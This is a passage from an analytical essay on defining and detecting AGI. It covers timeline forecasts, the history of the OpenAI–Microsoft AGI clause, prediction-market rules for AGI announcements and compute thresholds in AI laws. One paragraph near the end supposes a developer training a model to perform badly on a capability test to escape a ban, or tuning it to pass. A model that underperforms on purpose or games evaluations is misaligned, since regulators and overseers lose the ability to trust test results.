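Suppose an AI laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and by June 2027 AI can program, design experiments and interpret results well enough to do their jobs. AI doesn't match ordinary adults on the rest of a parity test, such as understanding what people in a video are feeling, until June 2029. The laboratory already owns enough chips to run 1,000 artificial researchers, and it needs six months to organise them and complete its safety checks. The artificial researchers can then do the laboratory's work by December 2027, a year and a half before any AI passes the parity test.

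Whether the agents are ready before parity depends on the lag. With a lag of two and a half years, the most favourable case for the 30,000 experts, the agents would be ready only in December 2029, six months after parity. The reversed order is therefore much more likely in a small organisation that works entirely on computers than in a whole field of science.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the reverse order, with AI that can take over AI research arriving before AI that can do all white-collar work. An earlier date for one doesn't have to mean an earlier date for the other. In the discussion of the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter expected automated programmers sooner than Eli Lifland did, but expected it to take longer than he did for AI to be able to do all white-collar work.

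The reversed order might not last long. Mowshowitz expects that once AI can take over AI research, companies will use it to build better AI and quickly get systems that can do everything else. If the laboratory's artificial researchers doubled the pace of progress from December 2027, the remaining 18 months of work would take nine, and parity would arrive in September 2028 instead of June 2029. A forecaster who only tracked scores on parity tests would see little change until the last few months, although the most important event, AI taking over AI research, would already have happened.

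### Why definitions matter more near the target

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets nearer. A three-year gap between two versions of AGI hardly mattered when AGI seemed 40 years away, but it is a long time if the first version is a year away.

Forecasts for weakly general and general AI have moved closer together in years, but the choice between these two definitions matters about as much as before in relative terms. In October 2025, the median dates were more than five and a half years apart, according to the Metaculus page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A year later they were about three years apart. The wait for each had also shortened, and at both times general AI was forecast to be roughly four times as far away as weakly general AI.

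Irving's point is still right for anyone who has to act on a forecast, because laws and safety research take a certain amount of time no matter how close AGI is. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates under the two definitions were 24 and 93 years away, so the government would have been ready before either. If it started work in December 2026, it would be ready in December 2029, which is 11 months before the Metaculus date for general AI but about two years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research.

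## Who decides that the threshold has been passed

If a law or contract takes effect when AGI arrives, somebody has to decide on a particular day that AGI exists, and the people who lose money from that decision have to accept it. OpenAI and its backer Microsoft planned for such a decision for almost seven years, then rewrote their agreement so that it no longer required one.

### The AGI clause

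When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology. His announcement of the deal describes AGI as a system that can master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's Charter, published 15 months earlier, required only that AI outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that beat ordinary workers at most jobs but wasn't a world expert in anything would have counted as AGI under the Charter but not under the announcement.

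VentureBeat reported that, by November 2023, OpenAI had given the six members of its nonprofit board the power to determine when it had attained AGI. It also reported that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI, with the aim of leaving it to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago Law School told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual but legal. He said there could be a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. Siegler calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest, since OpenAI's own board could end Microsoft's rights.

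Microsoft seems to have obtained better protection in a 2023 agreement. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents OpenAI gave its investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

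Accounts differ on how this test related to the Charter's definition. The Decoder describes it as an extra condition, so AI would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Huxiu describes it as a second trigger, sufficient by itself to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. The word "could" in the test also leaves room for argument, because it makes the test depend on a forecast of what a company's systems are able to earn rather than on past earnings, which an accountant can check.

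The profit test nearly reversed the purpose of the clause, which was to let the board keep AGI out of investors' hands. Now the investors' full return had to be within reach before the threshold could count as passed. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft had little to fear in the meantime.

Profit is also weak evidence of intelligence. In the economic model by Imas and colleagues, competition leaves even a superintelligent AI firm with no profit. Conversely, a popular but narrow product could earn $100 billion from advertising.

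### From a panel to a calendar

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft added an outside judge. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on the outcome:

| Right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | On verification or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | On verification |
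| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | On AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to use models and products | In 2032, even if AGI came earlier |

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the revenue share at roughly 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, that share would be $6 billion, and every month the panel deliberated would be worth $500 million to one side or the other. Both companies would therefore have had good reason to care who sat on the panel.

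Transformer also points out that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Without a fixed definition, the choice of experts could determine the answer. Aguilera Briones tested a claim that existing systems were AGI against five families of definition, and only one supported it. A panel that favoured that family would have accepted the claim, while most other panels would have rejected it or asked for more data.

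The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the published terms gave it no way to start the process or declare AGI itself if OpenAI chose not to.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which might have raised doubts about its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft responded in a joint statement that they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for confirming that it had been reached (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition.

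Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the trigger with dates. Under terms announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The percentage stays the same, but total payments are capped. Microsoft keeps its licence for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone. Brockman later confirmed this.

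| Version | Evidence of AGI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023, public terms | No specific test | OpenAI's board, named as judge by 2023 |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not reported |
| October 2025, confirmed February 2026 | An unpublished definition | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies |
| April 2026 | None needed | Nobody |

The change made it much less risky for OpenAI's leaders to talk about AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars and started a dispute over the panel. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without either consequence. Huxiu lists the events in order but doesn't infer a motive, which is fair, since the companies had plenty of commercial reasons to simplify their deal.

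OpenAI's leaders didn't agree either. According to Huxiu, Sam Altman had told TIME about a week before the launch that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. To make a formal declaration, they would at least have had to settle on one answer.

### Betting on an announcement

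Prediction markets need a yes-or-no answer because they have to pay the winners. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies roughly a 12% chance. Most AGI contracts on the two largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, pay out if a company announces AGI, without defining the term.

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) records Polymarket's rule for settling the question and a price of 12% on 3 June 2026. ClearMarket grades markets on the clarity of their rules and gave this one a C. The main source for settling the market is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts, and the rule doesn't specify which takes precedence if they conflict.

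Kalshi has a contract on when OpenAI will achieve AGI, which Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces. Its contract on any company is stricter. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and calling a system "AGI-level" isn't enough.

On a plain reading, the September statements by Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang don't clearly settle any of these contracts.

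| Contract | What has to happen | Brockman's remarks | Huang's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI by end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable | No |
| Kalshi, OpenAI by end of 2029 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Probably not | No |
| Kalshi, any company by end of 2030 | A company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | Probably not | No |

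Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, and he credited AGI to OpenAI rather than to Nvidia. His earlier remark in March, "We've achieved AGI", is harder to judge under the contract that covers any company, because "we" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity.

Brockman is OpenAI's president, so he is surely an official representative. But he gave a personal opinion and left users to decide for themselves. A trader who bet yes could reply that Polymarket also counts credible reporting, and that Axios attributed the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI in its headline. That reply is probably wrong, because announcing an AGI era isn't the same as announcing that you have built AGI.

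Slightly different wording could have changed the result. In 2025, Manifold's market *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted statements key executives made on the model's release, and it resolved to no. A market on GPT-6 Astra with the same rule would have had a strong case for yes, since Brockman said "I do think we're there" at the launch briefing.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi employee decides whether events satisfy the rule. On Polymarket, an outcome stands unless somebody disputes it, in which case holders of a cryptocurrency token can vote on it.

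An unclear event can therefore have two official outcomes. Cardi B danced during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but nobody could tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi called this ambiguous and settled at the last price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket's contract initially resolved to yes, and traders disputed that result. ClearMarket's record predates Brockman's remarks and Solflare's pages are undated, so neither source shows how either platform ruled on the remarks.

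Even a clear rule of this kind measures what companies say. Ending the AGI clause didn't make any model more capable, but it should have raised the chance of an announcement, because an announcement no longer had contractual consequences. Solflare shows a 71% chance that some company will announce AGI before 2030 and a 44% chance that OpenAI will. The prices may come from different days, but small companies could also explain part of the gap. Kalshi accepts any private company that at least two major business news outlets have covered, and a start-up short of money might announce AGI for the publicity.

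Employees of an AI company could also profit by betting before an announcement. Kalshi bans anyone with material non-public information from trading on its contracts about any company, but the payout still depends on a claim that the company controls.

### What lawmakers use instead

Two of the main AI laws in force avoid the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as showing "significant generality" and being able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition doesn't compare AI with people, so it is neither a parity definition nor an institutional one, although it sounds close to AGI. Chatbots met this definition years before anyone at OpenAI announced an AGI era.

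The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, for example after a warning from a scientific panel. Unlike the panel in the Microsoft agreement, this one doesn't have to wait for a company to make a claim, and the Act lists criteria for the decision.

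California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, also defines "frontier models" by computing power, as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A count of training operations is easier to check than intelligence, but it becomes a less accurate guide as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using only a ninth as many, well below the European threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, which partly solves this problem.

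The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A list of traits is neither a parity definition nor an institutional one. It lets a government act before superintelligence exists, but as Reason's title suggests, a list that is too broad could cover systems people already use.

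Lawmakers could use a capability test instead, but they would have to account for the developer's incentives. Under the old Microsoft agreement, OpenAI would have gained by passing, and could have trained a model on thousands of tasks like those in the test. Under a ban, a developer would gain by failing, so it might leave out a useful tool or train the model to do badly. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from about 63% to just under 99%. Lawmakers would need to specify the harness, keep the tasks secret and have an independent body run the test.

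### Whether to drop the term

According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing an agreement that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will define what that means when the time comes. A more specific phrase than "AGI" doesn't help much if the company can still choose its definition afterwards.

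The best argument for dropping the term AGI is what happened with Astra. Brockman's talk of AGI had no formal effect. But OpenAI also determined that Astra could reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was still judging its own product, but because the threshold was specific, its staff knew what to test and how to respond to the result.

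Dates are even simpler and suit a commercial contract in which both sides mainly want to know how long they will be paid. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term, and few businesses would want billions of dollars to depend on one. Huxiu adds that AI developers wrote all four of the main definitions it compares, so they are trying to meet a standard they set themselves.

But a date stays fixed whatever happens. If AI took over most office work in 2028, Microsoft would still have its licence until 2032, and the original promise to keep such a system for humanity would have no force in the agreement. Lists of specific capabilities may be incomplete. A government can list hacking and weapons design, but a general system may be dangerous or valuable because of something nobody thought to list.

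OpenAI also can't drop the word while its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. VentureBeat noted in 2023 that the for-profit company was legally bound to pursue that mission. If AGI is only a "spiritual concept", it is hard to see how a court or regulator could tell whether OpenAI had fulfilled it.

Contracts and laws can combine a fixed date with a judgement about AI. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's research rights would have ended in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. A rule like that can allow for an early breakthrough and limit how long the parties argue about whether AGI has been reached, as long as they publish what the panel has to verify.
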